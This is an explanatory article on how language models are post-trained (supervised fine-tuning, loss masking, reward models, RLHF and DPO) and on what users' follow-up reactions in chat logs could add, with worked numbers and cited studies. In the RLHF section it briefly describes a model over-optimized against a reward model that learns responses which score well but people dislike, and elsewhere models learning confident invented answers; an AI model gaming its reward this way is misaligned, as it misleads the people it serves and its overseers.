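# Teaching language models how people react in conversation

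## How a base model becomes a conversational assistant

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are large language models that answer requests in ordinary language. Developers build them in two broad phases. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers adapt that model to conversation, usually by training it on examples of good answers and then on people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

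The examples of good answers are mostly pairs of one request and one answer. In a real conversation, the person might then say thanks, point out a mistake, rephrase the request or close the window. The pairs don't include these reactions. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with annotators' judgements, logged messages from users, simulated users and signals such as thumbs-up clicks. Whether the gap matters depends partly on how each training step uses the person's replies.

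### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability, and repeats this across the whole collection of training text. A base model is a model that has had only this training.

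Nothing in that objective requires the model to answer a question. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. This is a reasonable prediction, because many documents are quizzes or worksheets, where the most likely text after one question is another question.

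In an exercise in the same chapter, the reader trains a small base model, the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, on requests and answers and prints its output every 50 steps. At step 0 the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps it gives short answers and stops. The model presumably already had the knowledge of capitals, and training changed the kind of text it produces after a question.

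### A conversation in symbols

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use a notation that makes the missing part easy to see. Let $o_0$ be the user's opening message, $y_1$ the model's first response, $o_1$ the user's answer to that response, and so on:

$$o_0,\; y_1,\; o_1,\; y_2,\; o_2,\; \dots$$

Each letter stands for a turn, a whole message by one party. The context of a response is everything before it, so the context of $y_2$ is $x_2 = (o_0, y_1, o_1)$. An instruction-response pair contains only $o_0$ and $y_1$.

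*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) quotes a user's message to an assistant: "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Suppose the user had first asked for a plot of monthly sales, and the assistant had drawn the curve correctly but left the axes unlabeled. The request is then $o_0$, the unlabeled plot $y_1$, the quoted message $o_1$ and the corrected plot $y_2$. Reducing this conversation to an instruction-response pair can keep $o_0$ and $y_1$ but drop the user's feedback and the corrected plot. A model trained on that pair gets the unlabeled plot as an example to imitate.

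The sentence about the y-axis is a reaction, which is anything a person says or does after a response, including leaving. A reaction in words is a follow-up message. This one carries implicit feedback because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it implies that the first response did not fully satisfy the request, though nobody asked the user to judge it. Clicking a thumbs-down button would be explicit feedback, because the button is there to collect users' judgments.

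When a user leaves, their reaction is hard to interpret because it produces no text. Kleine Buening and colleagues define $o_t$ only for conversations that continue. They found that around 6,000 of the about 20,000 real conversations with chat models in WildFeedback consisted of one prompt and one response. Those users may have got what they needed or given up, and it is impossible to tell which from the text alone.

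### Supervised fine-tuning and the mask

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on conversations, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. Developers first run each conversation through a chat template, a small program that writes all the turns into one string of tokens, with special markers for who is speaking and where each turn ends. When someone uses the model, the software builds the same kind of string and ends it with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then answers by continuing the string, just as it would continue any other document, until it produces the marker that closes the turn.

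Because the string contains the user's words as well as the assistant's, developers have to decide which tokens the model should learn to predict. They do this with a mask. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), a paper on models that reason about images, writes out a masked loss of this form, given here with $z_i$ for the $i$-th token of the string:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} m_i \log p_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i})$$

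Here $p_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i})$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $z_i$, given all earlier tokens. The weight $m_i$ is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss, usually the assistant's, and 0 for tokens that don't, usually the user's. A counted token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3, so lowering the loss means raising the probability of the counted tokens.

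The model still reads a token with weight 0 as context for later tokens. Masked training on the full plot conversation would therefore teach the model how to respond after a user complains about a missing label, but not to predict the complaint.

Thinking Machines' *Rendering*, a tutorial for the company's training service, shows the training weight of each token in a short conversation about naked mole rats. The user asks which rodent lives longest, gets an answer, and then asks how these animals live so long. The conversation has 100 tokens, including the opening instruction and markers. By default, only the 32 tokens of the last answer count toward training. If a developer includes all of the assistant's messages, 47 tokens count. The user's follow-up question has weight 0 in both cases because, according to the tutorial, a model should not need to memorize the questions.

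The choice between those two settings matters more for real conversations than for polished examples. If the model trains only on the last answer, it learns from the labelled plot $y_2$, with the complaint as context. If it trains on every answer, the update also raises the probability of $y_1$, the plot the user complained about. This does little harm when someone has written every answer in the dataset to be a good one, but logs of real use can include bad answers.

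### How common masking is

Current documentation mostly treats masking as normal practice. The RLHF Book lists it among the standard differences between pretraining and instruction tuning, and describes two variants, one that computes the loss on only the final answer and one that computes it on every answer. The training toolkit LLaMA Factory, according to its *Arguments* page, by default neither trains on prompts nor restricts training to the current turn, so all of the assistant's answers count toward the loss. XTuner's *Chat Template Description* specifies that only the last assistant message counts toward the loss when the data include written-out reasoning.

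Recent models are trained in similar ways. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a language model. The version that answers directly trains on every assistant turn and masks all other tokens. The version that reasons before answering trains only on the final assistant turn of each sample, but its developers make up to five samples from each conversation, each ending at a different assistant turn, so earlier answers also serve as targets. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue between characters with written biographies, compares a loss on all tokens with a loss on only the final turn, and uses the final-turn loss for all the fine-tuned models in its main experiments.

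The exception is TRL, Hugging Face's training library. According to its *SFT Trainer* documentation, TRL excludes the prompt from the loss by default when a dataset separates prompts from completions. When a dataset stores each conversation as a plain list of messages, the default loss covers the entire sequence, so the model is also trained to write the user's turns unless the developer sets an option to restrict the loss to the assistant's.

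SFT can therefore train a model on human reactions. With TRL's default on such data, "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" becomes a prediction target. The loss on this reaction, $o_1$, trains the model to produce it in the user's role after the answer with the unlabeled plot, $y_1$, but no term in the formula makes $y_1$ itself less likely. Training on the reaction could improve the first answer only indirectly, through whatever the model learns about people by imitating them.

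Defaults and published recipes are also weak evidence of how often developers change the settings, or of how the largest commercial systems are trained. Yang notes in *Post-training*, a lecture for Stanford's natural language processing course, that OpenAI and similar companies keep details of their training secret, including the data.

### Preference comparisons and reward models

One weakness of SFT is that it penalizes every departure from the example answer token by token, regardless of how serious the departure is. Yang illustrates this with the sentence "Avatar is a fantasy TV show". Replacing "fantasy" with "adventure" is a small slip and replacing it with "musical" is a real error, but the loss doesn't distinguish between them. Some requests, such as one for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, also have no single right answer to imitate.

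One remedy is to ask people how good an answer is and train the model towards answers they rate highly. Asking a person about every answer costs too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. Ratings on a scale are also noisy. In Yang's example, the same summary of a news story about an earthquake might get 4.1, 6.6 or 3.2. People are often more consistent when they choose between two answers. Each choice produces a preference comparison, which consists of a context $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

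To get from choices to scores, developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It treats the probability that a person prefers one response as a function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives the labelled plot a score of 2.0 and the bare plot 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5) = 1/(1+e^{-1.5}) \approx 0.82$, so the model predicts that people will choose the labelled plot about 82% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picks the labelled plot, the loss is about 0.20. If the annotator picks the bare one, the loss is about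 1.70, and the update moves the two scores towards each other.

A preference comparison is a kind of human reaction, but it gives the reward model only a little information about $y_1$. It records which plot the annotator preferred without recording that the y-axis was the reason, and the annotator may never have needed the plot. A reward model can still learn that labels matter, but only from many comparisons in which labelled plots win, whereas the user in the example stated the reason in seven words.

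### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to use. Training starts from a copy of an existing model, normally one that has been through SFT. The copy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, went through these steps. The quantity that training maximizes, on average over the model's own responses, is

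$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from, and $\beta$ a number that the developer sets. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. Averaged over the model's responses, the logarithm equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the labelled plot 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is $0.1 \times \log 20 \approx 0.30$, and the plot's score of 2.0 counts as 1.70.

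The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates what people want. Yang warns that human preferences are unreliable and that models of those preferences are even less reliable. If training optimizes too hard for the reward model's score, the language model learns to produce responses that score well but that people do not like.

The model produces a response to a context, the reward model scores it, and the score is used to update the model. No person replies to the model during this process.

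Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It rests on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The best possible model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. Yang turns this equation around to express the reward through the probabilities: it equals $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the context alone. In the Bradley-Terry formula that extra term appears in both scores and cancels, which leaves a loss that contains only quantities a developer can compute:

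$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the recorded comparisons. Before training, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. Suppose training makes the labelled plot ten times as probable as before and the bare plot a tenth as probable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the default in LLaMA Factory, the predicted preference for the labelled plot rises only to about 61%, so minimizing the loss still raises the labelled plot's probability relative to the bare plot's.

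### Where the complaint about the y-axis enters

The table follows the user's sentence through these steps.

| Training step | What the data contain | Role of "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Documents of many kinds | Prediction target, if the collection includes a dialogue like this one |
| SFT on instruction-response pairs | $o_0, y_1$ | Absent |
| SFT on whole conversations, user turns masked | $o_0, y_1, o_1, y_2$ | Context for $y_2$ |
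| SFT on whole conversations, no mask | $o_0, y_1, o_1, y_2$ | Context for $y_2$, and prediction target |
| Reward model or DPO, comparing first responses | $o_0$ and two versions of $y_1$ | Absent |
| Reward model or DPO, comparing second responses | $o_0, y_1, o_1$ and two versions of $y_2$ | Context for both versions |
| Reinforcement learning against the reward model | A context, a new response and its score | Absent, unless the developer includes it in the context |

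None of these steps uses the complaint itself to change the first answer. The model learns to repair a plot after someone objects if the complaint is part of the context, and to write the objection if the complaint is a prediction target. An annotator who compares two first answers can push the model towards labelled axes, but this requires a second plot and a second person, even though the user had already said what was wrong with the first plot. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that such follow-up messages typically go unused, and propose a way to train on $o_1$ directly.

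## Theoretical arguments for and against learning from example answers alone

Fine-tuning data that contains only requests and good answers includes no complaints like the one about the y-axis. This may be harmless, since a good answer may be good whatever the user says next, but theorists have given several reasons to expect problems. Some of these reasons have little to do with how people react, and there are serious counterarguments to most of them.

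### What pairs leave open about people

The most direct argument starts from the definition of an instruction-response pair. It is a derivation with made-up numbers, not an experimental result. The probability of a short conversation splits into three factors:

$$P(o_0, y_1, o_1) = P(o_0)\; P(y_1 \mid o_0)\; P(o_1 \mid o_0, y_1)$$

The factors describe what people ask, how the writers of example answers respond, and how people react to the response. Pairs don't include the reaction, $o_1$, so they don't determine the last factor.

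Suppose people send in cover letters and ask for comments. Half of the example answers are blunt critiques and half are gentle ones. In population A, 80% of people come back with a revised letter after a blunt critique and 20% leave, while after a gentle critique 20% revise and 80% leave. In population B, these percentages are reversed.

If both populations send the same requests and the writers answer them in the same way, any set of pairs is as probable under A as under B, so neither more pairs nor a larger model helps to tell the populations apart. A model that imitates the pairs perfectly will be blunt half the time, and $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 50\%$ of its users will revise their letters in either population. Always being blunt would raise that share to 80% in population A but lower it to 20% in population B, and nothing in the data shows which population the model is serving.

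A few reactions would be enough to decide between A and B. After a blunt critique, people are four times as likely to revise their letter in A as in B, and four times as likely to leave in B as in A. If four people revise and one leaves, the evidence favours A by $4^4 / 4 = 64$ to 1.

The derivation assumes that the model has no other source of information about people. But a base model has already trained on forum threads and written dialogues, where someone asks, someone else answers and the first person comes back to thank them or argue, so it starts fine-tuning with some estimate of how people react. That estimate comes mostly from people reacting to other people, and they may react differently to a machine. The model also may not use its predictions when it answers, since the SFT loss has no term that favours an answer for being well received. How well models can write the user's turn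 has to be tested by experiment.

The derivation also assumes that writers ignore who will read their answers, but good writers take their readers into account. A careers adviser who knows population A might write blunt critiques 80% of the time, while one who knows population B might do so only 20% of the time. The two sets of pairs would then differ, and a model could learn to suit its readers by copying people who already do. This is probably the better reply, because it explains how SFT can produce a tactful assistant without any recorded reactions. But the pairs then reflect the writers' beliefs about their readers, which may be wrong. A dataset with 80% blunt critiques could come from well-informed writers writing for A or misinformed writers writing for B.

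For many requests, a model doesn't need to know how people respond to its answers. Nearly everyone who asks for the capital of France wants the same answer, and a model can learn to give it from example answers alone.

### How mistakes accumulate over a conversation

An older argument comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert from recorded demonstrations. SFT is imitation learning with the writer of the example answers as the expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the learner's actions affect which situations it meets next. A good driver rarely leaves the road, so recordings of good driving contain little about getting back onto it. Similarly, a writer who always labels a chart's axes never receives a complaint about missing labels, and so never demonstrates how to answer one.

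Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the resulting bound as

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \epsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. The learner is $\hat\pi$, the expert is $\pi^*$, and $\epsilon$ is the learner's average probability of departing from the expert in situations that the expert gets into. Roughly, the chance of at least one departure in $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$, and in the worst case a departure ruins all $T$ steps. Multiplying the two gives $T^2\epsilon$.

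Interactive learning adds training examples from situations that the learner itself reaches. In DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, a learner first trains on an expert's demonstrations and then acts for itself. The expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached. The learner trains again on all the examples so far, and the cycle repeats. If the learner has error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches by its own actions, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can correct a mistake almost at once, $u$ is about 1 and the bound grows as $T\epsilon$.

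The table gives the expected number of extra bad turns in a conversation where the assistant has ten turns ($T = 10$). The third column uses a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from an example by Kääriäinen (2006), in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. The numbers in that column match a sequence in which one mistake makes every later item wrong until a second mistake reverses the effect.

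| Error rate $\epsilon$ | Interactive bound, $uT\epsilon$ with $u = 1$ | Kääriäinen's sequence | Imitation bound, $T^2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |

In the last row, the imitation bound allows all ten turns to be bad. No model can do worse than that, so the bound is uninformative at that error rate. If each token counts as a step, an error rate of only 0.1% is enough to make the bound uninformative for a conversation with 1,000 generated tokens.

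A worst-case bound is an upper limit for every problem that meets its assumptions. Kääriäinen's sequence shows that quadratic growth occurs in some problems, but not that it occurs in conversation. $u$ stays small when the user can correct the conversation, for example by asking for a label on the y-axis, but a user who believes a wrong answer and leaves can't correct it. If errors can't be repaired, $u$ can grow in proportion to $T$, and interactive learning then has no better guarantee than imitation. $\epsilon$ is also measured in different situations for the two bounds, so a model with a 5% error rate in the expert's conversations might have a much higher one in its own. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, on *Super Mario Bros.* and on handwriting recognition, none of which involves a conversation.

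Instruction-response pairs give a weaker guarantee than the bound implies, because the bound assumes a known error rate across all $T$ steps of the expert's conversations. The pairs contain only the first answer, so they put no limit on the error rate from the second answer onwards. Training on whole conversations written by experts would fix this, though these conversations would still contain few replies to bad answers.

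Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the gap between imitation and interactive learning is smaller than people had thought. They analyse imitation with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses one set of parameters throughout, the imitator's shortfall in performance is guaranteed to grow at most linearly with the length of the task. Without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on that guarantee. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse. Simplified tests with language generation gave a similar but less clear result.

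Foster and colleagues' result for consistent experts doesn't carry over easily to example answers, because many people write them and the same person might phrase an answer differently on another day. For experts who vary like this, they show that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general, although they recover linear growth under a condition similar to the one that keeps $u$ small. Their main analysis also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats the case where none does. In that case, next-token prediction can multiply the unavoidable error by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the sequence's length, and efficient changes to the training objective are unlikely to improve this substantially in the worst case. The paper leaves open whether access to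 the expert during training would help.

### When the writer knows more than the model

More accurate imitation of the expert would reduce compounding errors, but a different problem would remain even with perfect imitation and unlimited data. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain it with a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model trains on records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

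This model predicts the expert perfectly. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. If the model makes the choice instead and randomly picks box 1, it again predicts a prize with certainty, because in its training data whoever opened box 1 found one. The real chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model has treated its own random choice as evidence about where the prize is.

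With $\theta$ for the location of the prize and $a$ for the choice of box, the difference is

$$P(\theta = a \mid a) = 1, \qquad P(\theta = a \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta = a) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the mathematics of causation, marks an action imposed from outside, so the action is not evidence of its usual causes. Unlike the model's choice, the expert's choice depended on the location of the prize, so it is evidence of that location.

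Something similar could happen with a parcel company's support staff, who can look up each parcel while they chat with customers. Suppose a developer trains a model on the chats but not the tracking records. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the model writes "Leeds" because staff often mention Leeds. It then continues as an employee would after looking up the parcel, perhaps by giving the opening hours of the Leeds depot.

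Ortega and colleagues illustrate how such an error persists using a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If it treats its own pull as though the expert had made it, the probability it assigns to arm 3 being the best rises from 20% to 33%, even though the arm has just failed. If it treats the pull as an intervention and learns only from the result, that probability falls to about 8%. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, the model that treated its pulls as the expert's settled on a wrong arm. The model that treated its pulls as interventions ended up mostly on the best arm in all three. These runs illustrate the mechanism, but three are too few to measure how often it occurs.

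By this argument, a model can learn about the world from people's reactions to what it says, but not from its own messages. If the customer replies that the Leeds depot has no record of the parcel, that is evidence about where the parcel is. An instruction-response pair leaves out such evidence because it ends before the person replies. Ortega and colleagues note that the error is small when messages from outside reveal most of what the expert knew, but can be large when they reveal little.

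The remedy Ortega and colleagues propose resembles DAgger. The model acts, an expert who knows the hidden facts says what they would have done, and the model trains on that. A fixed collection of demonstrations can't supply the expert's responses to the model's own actions. Once the model says "Leeds" where the employee said "Bristol", the rest of the recorded chat no longer follows from what was said. Using another recording that contains "Leeds" doesn't solve the problem, because the parcel in that one may really have been in Leeds. They add that this bias remains however capable the model is and however much data it has, whereas DAgger's advantage over plain imitation shrinks as the imitation improves.

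The argument applies only when the employee had information that the model lacks. If the developer puts the tracking record into the context, the model has it too and the problem disappears. The paper also contains no measurements on language models. It opens with an imaginary conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps going back to cheeseburgers after the customer has told it that the menu is tacos.

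### Facts the model does not know

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, raises a related worry about factual questions. His post expands on a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI, one of the researchers behind InstructGPT. Goldberg had wondered why anyone would use reinforcement learning when people can write good answers for a model to copy.

Part of Goldberg's explanation is that example answers show the learner what is right but never tell it that an answer of its own is wrong. A careless teacher can therefore leave the learner with a wrong rule by omitting the examples that contradict it. If the learner can propose its own answers and is told which ones are wrong, a truthful teacher can't mislead it this way. Goldberg finds this convincing in theory but less important in practice than his main argument, which concerns questions that the model has to answer from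 what it learned in pretraining.

The developer doesn't know which facts the model has learned. If an example answer states a fact the model already has, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to retrieve it. If the model doesn't have the fact, SFT still raises the probability of the answer. The model may memorize that one pair, which is harmless but of little use, or it may generalize and learn to give confident answers to questions it can't answer. Training that scores the model's own answers discourages invention, because most invented answers are wrong and score poorly.

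Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for "I don't know" and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. With illustrative scores of 1, 0 and −3, a model that is right with probability $p$ has an expected score of $p - 3(1-p)$ if it answers, which is above zero only if $p$ exceeds 75%. A model with a 40% chance of being right has an expected score of −1.4, so "I don't know" is the better response. The SFT loss does not distinguish between wrong answers and "I don't know" in this way. Goldberg concedes that a model may never produce "I don't know", which would leave nothing to reward, and that it may also learn to produce it too often.

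This argument concerns factual accuracy, not how listeners react. A scorer can check a date against an encyclopedia without knowing how the person who asked will take the answer. Users may be poor scorers of facts, since people often ask because they don't know. Goldberg also uses "reinforcement learning" more broadly than most researchers do, to mean any method that relies on an external score. By that definition, DPO on judgements of the model's own answers would count. The argument therefore supports having someone or something judge the model's own answers, not any particular algorithm.

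A commenter on Goldberg's post pointed to a chart in the InstructGPT paper. By the commenter's reading, it shows that the SFT models made things up less often than both the base models and the models that went on to reinforcement learning (RL). One would expect the opposite if SFT taught models to make things up and RL corrected it.

The chart in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a bar for SFT, averaged over three model sizes. The best-known numbers from this comparison are hallucination rates of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for the original GPT-3, so they don't show what reinforcement learning added to SFT. Another commenter replied that, with the sizes separated, SFT had the lower rate only for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. If so, the objection is weaker but still holds for the model that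 mattered most.

Neither side of that exchange settles Goldberg's claim, because the chart from Ouyang and colleagues counts hallucinations on closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing, where the answer should contain nothing that isn't in the text provided. Goldberg explicitly leaves such tasks out of his main argument and thinks SFT handles them well. The same paper's results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true and informative, are more relevant. The models trained with reinforcement learning did slightly better there than GPT-3, with one exception among the smallest models, but this again compares them with GPT-3 rather than with SFT. The paper therefore gives no good reason to think that SFT makes models invent more, but it doesn't refute Goldberg's claim about unknown facts either.

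Other commenters objected that fine-tuning can teach the missing fact as well as the habit of answering if it changes all of a model's parameters. That would solve the problem for facts in the training set, but Goldberg's worry is about questions outside it.

### When judging is easier than writing

Goldberg's case for scoring leaves it unclear where the benefit comes from. In RLHF, people judge a limited number of answers, and a reward model trained on those judgements scores the rest. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this procedure can't create information about what people want. Training the reward model can only lose information from the judgements, and using it to score more of the language model's own answers doesn't add any new human judgements.

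RLHF and direct training on the comparisons provably arrive at the same model under idealized conditions, where the reward model and the language model can express the same set of functions and training finds the exact optimum. Another theorem concerns a version of SPIN, a method that treats each example answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. On average, this version's updates are identical to those of SFT. In this setting, negative feedback on the model's own answers therefore adds nothing if nobody has looked at them.

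In practice, it does help to train a reward model first and use it to rank the model's own outputs. Swamy and colleagues trained models to write summaries, using the same human comparisons, starting model and optimizer for both methods. The offline version ran DPO directly on the comparisons. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher, even as the researchers varied the amount of data.

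Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Training on comparisons can then learn a simple scoring rule first and look for a model that scores well under it, which is easier than searching through all possible models. In line with this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size. Almost tripling the online training data by adding prompts barely changed the results, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the extra samples simply make the optimization easier.

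If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, which need little planning, online training gained about one percentage point at most. They then scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. To judge by that measure, a model would have to know the reference summary, and it could then copy it. Online training brought no gain in this case. These tests make the explanation more credible, although all of them involve summarization with fairly small models. The theory also implies that the gap should disappear with enough human comparisons, but the researchers could not check this with their data.

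The experiments start from preference comparisons, not example answers, though Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to SFT. If it also applies to conversation, reinforcement learning should help with some reactions more than others. Checking that a plot has labels on both axes is much easier than drawing the plot, so a reward model could learn the rule from a modest number of judgements. The cover letters are harder because a judge who doesn't know whether the reader belongs to population A or B can't predict the reader's reaction any better than the writer can. Reinforcement learning can't make up for that without judgements or reactions from the people concerned.

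Swamy and colleagues expect online training to have a larger advantage in conversations with several turns, because these require more planning, but they did not test this. InstructGPT's training doesn't test it either, since each round ended after the reward model scored one response. In a test with several turns, a person or a program would have to write the user's next message after each new answer from the model.

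## What people's reactions contain, from records of real conversations

Logs of real conversations include people's replies to a response, which instruction-response pairs leave out. How much a model could learn from these replies depends on what people write, how often they reply and how reliably anyone can interpret them. Psychologists studied how listeners respond to speakers long before chat assistants existed, and some recent studies of chat logs build on their work.

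### How listeners complete what a speaker starts

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argued that contributing to a conversation takes more than saying the right sentence. The speaker and listener must also reach a shared belief that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for their current purposes. Clark and Schaefer call this process grounding.

In one of Clark and Schaefer's recorded examples, a man asks another man "how much does Norman get off", meaning time off. The listener says "pardon", the first man repeats the question, and the listener answers "oh, only Friday and Monday". According to them, the first man has not succeeded in asking his question until the listener answers and he does not correct the answer. The "pardon" showed that his first attempt had failed. If the listener had said "about six hundred pounds a month", that answer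 would have shown that he had misunderstood the question.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the words a speaker utters a "presentation" and use "contribution" only for what the speaker achieves with them. In an instruction-response pair, the request counts as a contribution because a relevant answer is evidence that its writer understood the request. The answer, $y_1$, is still only a presentation because no reaction follows it.

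In *On Clark and Schaefer’s Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, Traum lists the ways of showing understanding that Clark and Schaefer considered. From strongest to weakest, listeners can repeat the speaker's words, show how they interpreted them, say "uh huh", make a relevant next remark, or continue to pay attention. Typed chats don't record nods or attention, so their logs mostly contain next remarks. Traum objects that these can be poor evidence of understanding, because a listener who moves on may have accepted what the speaker said or may be oblivious to it. He also points out that readers often need to see what comes later to tell what an utterance was for, which makes it hard to label messages one at a time.

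### Four kinds of information

Grounding theory is about understanding, but a user can understand an answer and still not want it. The user who wrote "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" presumably understood the plot and wanted a better one. It therefore helps to separate four things a developer might want to learn from a reaction.

A developer may want to know what the person will probably say next, which is the factor $P(o_1 \mid o_0, y_1)$ missing from the cover letter example. The developer may also want to know whether the response satisfied the person and, if not, what was wrong with it. The message about the y-axis helps with all three questions, but it doesn't show how the whole conversation turned out, such as whether the person ended up with a usable plot.

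A reaction can contain one kind of information without the others. A model might correctly predict that a user will write "continue" after the first chapter of a story without learning whether the user likes the story. A "thank you" indicates satisfaction but not which part of the answer was useful.

Asking users for feedback produces a different mix of reactions from reading their unprompted messages. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that estimated how satisfied its partner was and, when the estimate was low, asked what it should have said instead. They released 513,000 messages from its conversations, 42,000 satisfaction ratings and 62,000 written suggestions for better replies. The suggestions describe the fault in detail, but they don't show what people would have said if the chatbot had not asked.

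The table gives what each source can supply in principle.

| Data source | Probable next message | Satisfaction | What was wrong | How the conversation turned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-response pairs | No | No | No | No |
| Preference comparisons | No | Only which answer an annotator preferred | Only if annotators give reasons | Only if annotators compare whole conversations |
| Ratings and thumbs-up clicks | No | Yes, for users who respond | No | Only if users rate the whole conversation |
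| Corrections requested from users | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Logs of separate conversations | Yes | When the user's words reveal it | When the user explains | Rarely |
| Logs that link each user's conversations | Yes | As above, plus some silent failures | When the user explains | Partly, if the user returns with the same request |
| Simulated users | A model's guess | A model's guess | A model's guess | A model's guess |

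Logs are the only source in the table that contains real examples of what people say next. They can also provide some of everything else, but how much depends on how often users comment on an answer.

### How often users comment on answers

Most of the evidence comes from two public collections. WildChat contains over a million conversations with OpenAI's models, from people who got free access in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, and many of its users came to a website to compare models.

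Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback that users gave without being asked. They adapted four categories of negative feedback from earlier work by Petrak and colleagues and added one for positive feedback. One of the researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that had more than one exchange and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. The researcher found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations, or about a third.

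| Type of feedback | What the user does | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Makes the same request again | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have included | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Make aware with correction | Points out an error and explains how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Only points out an error | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
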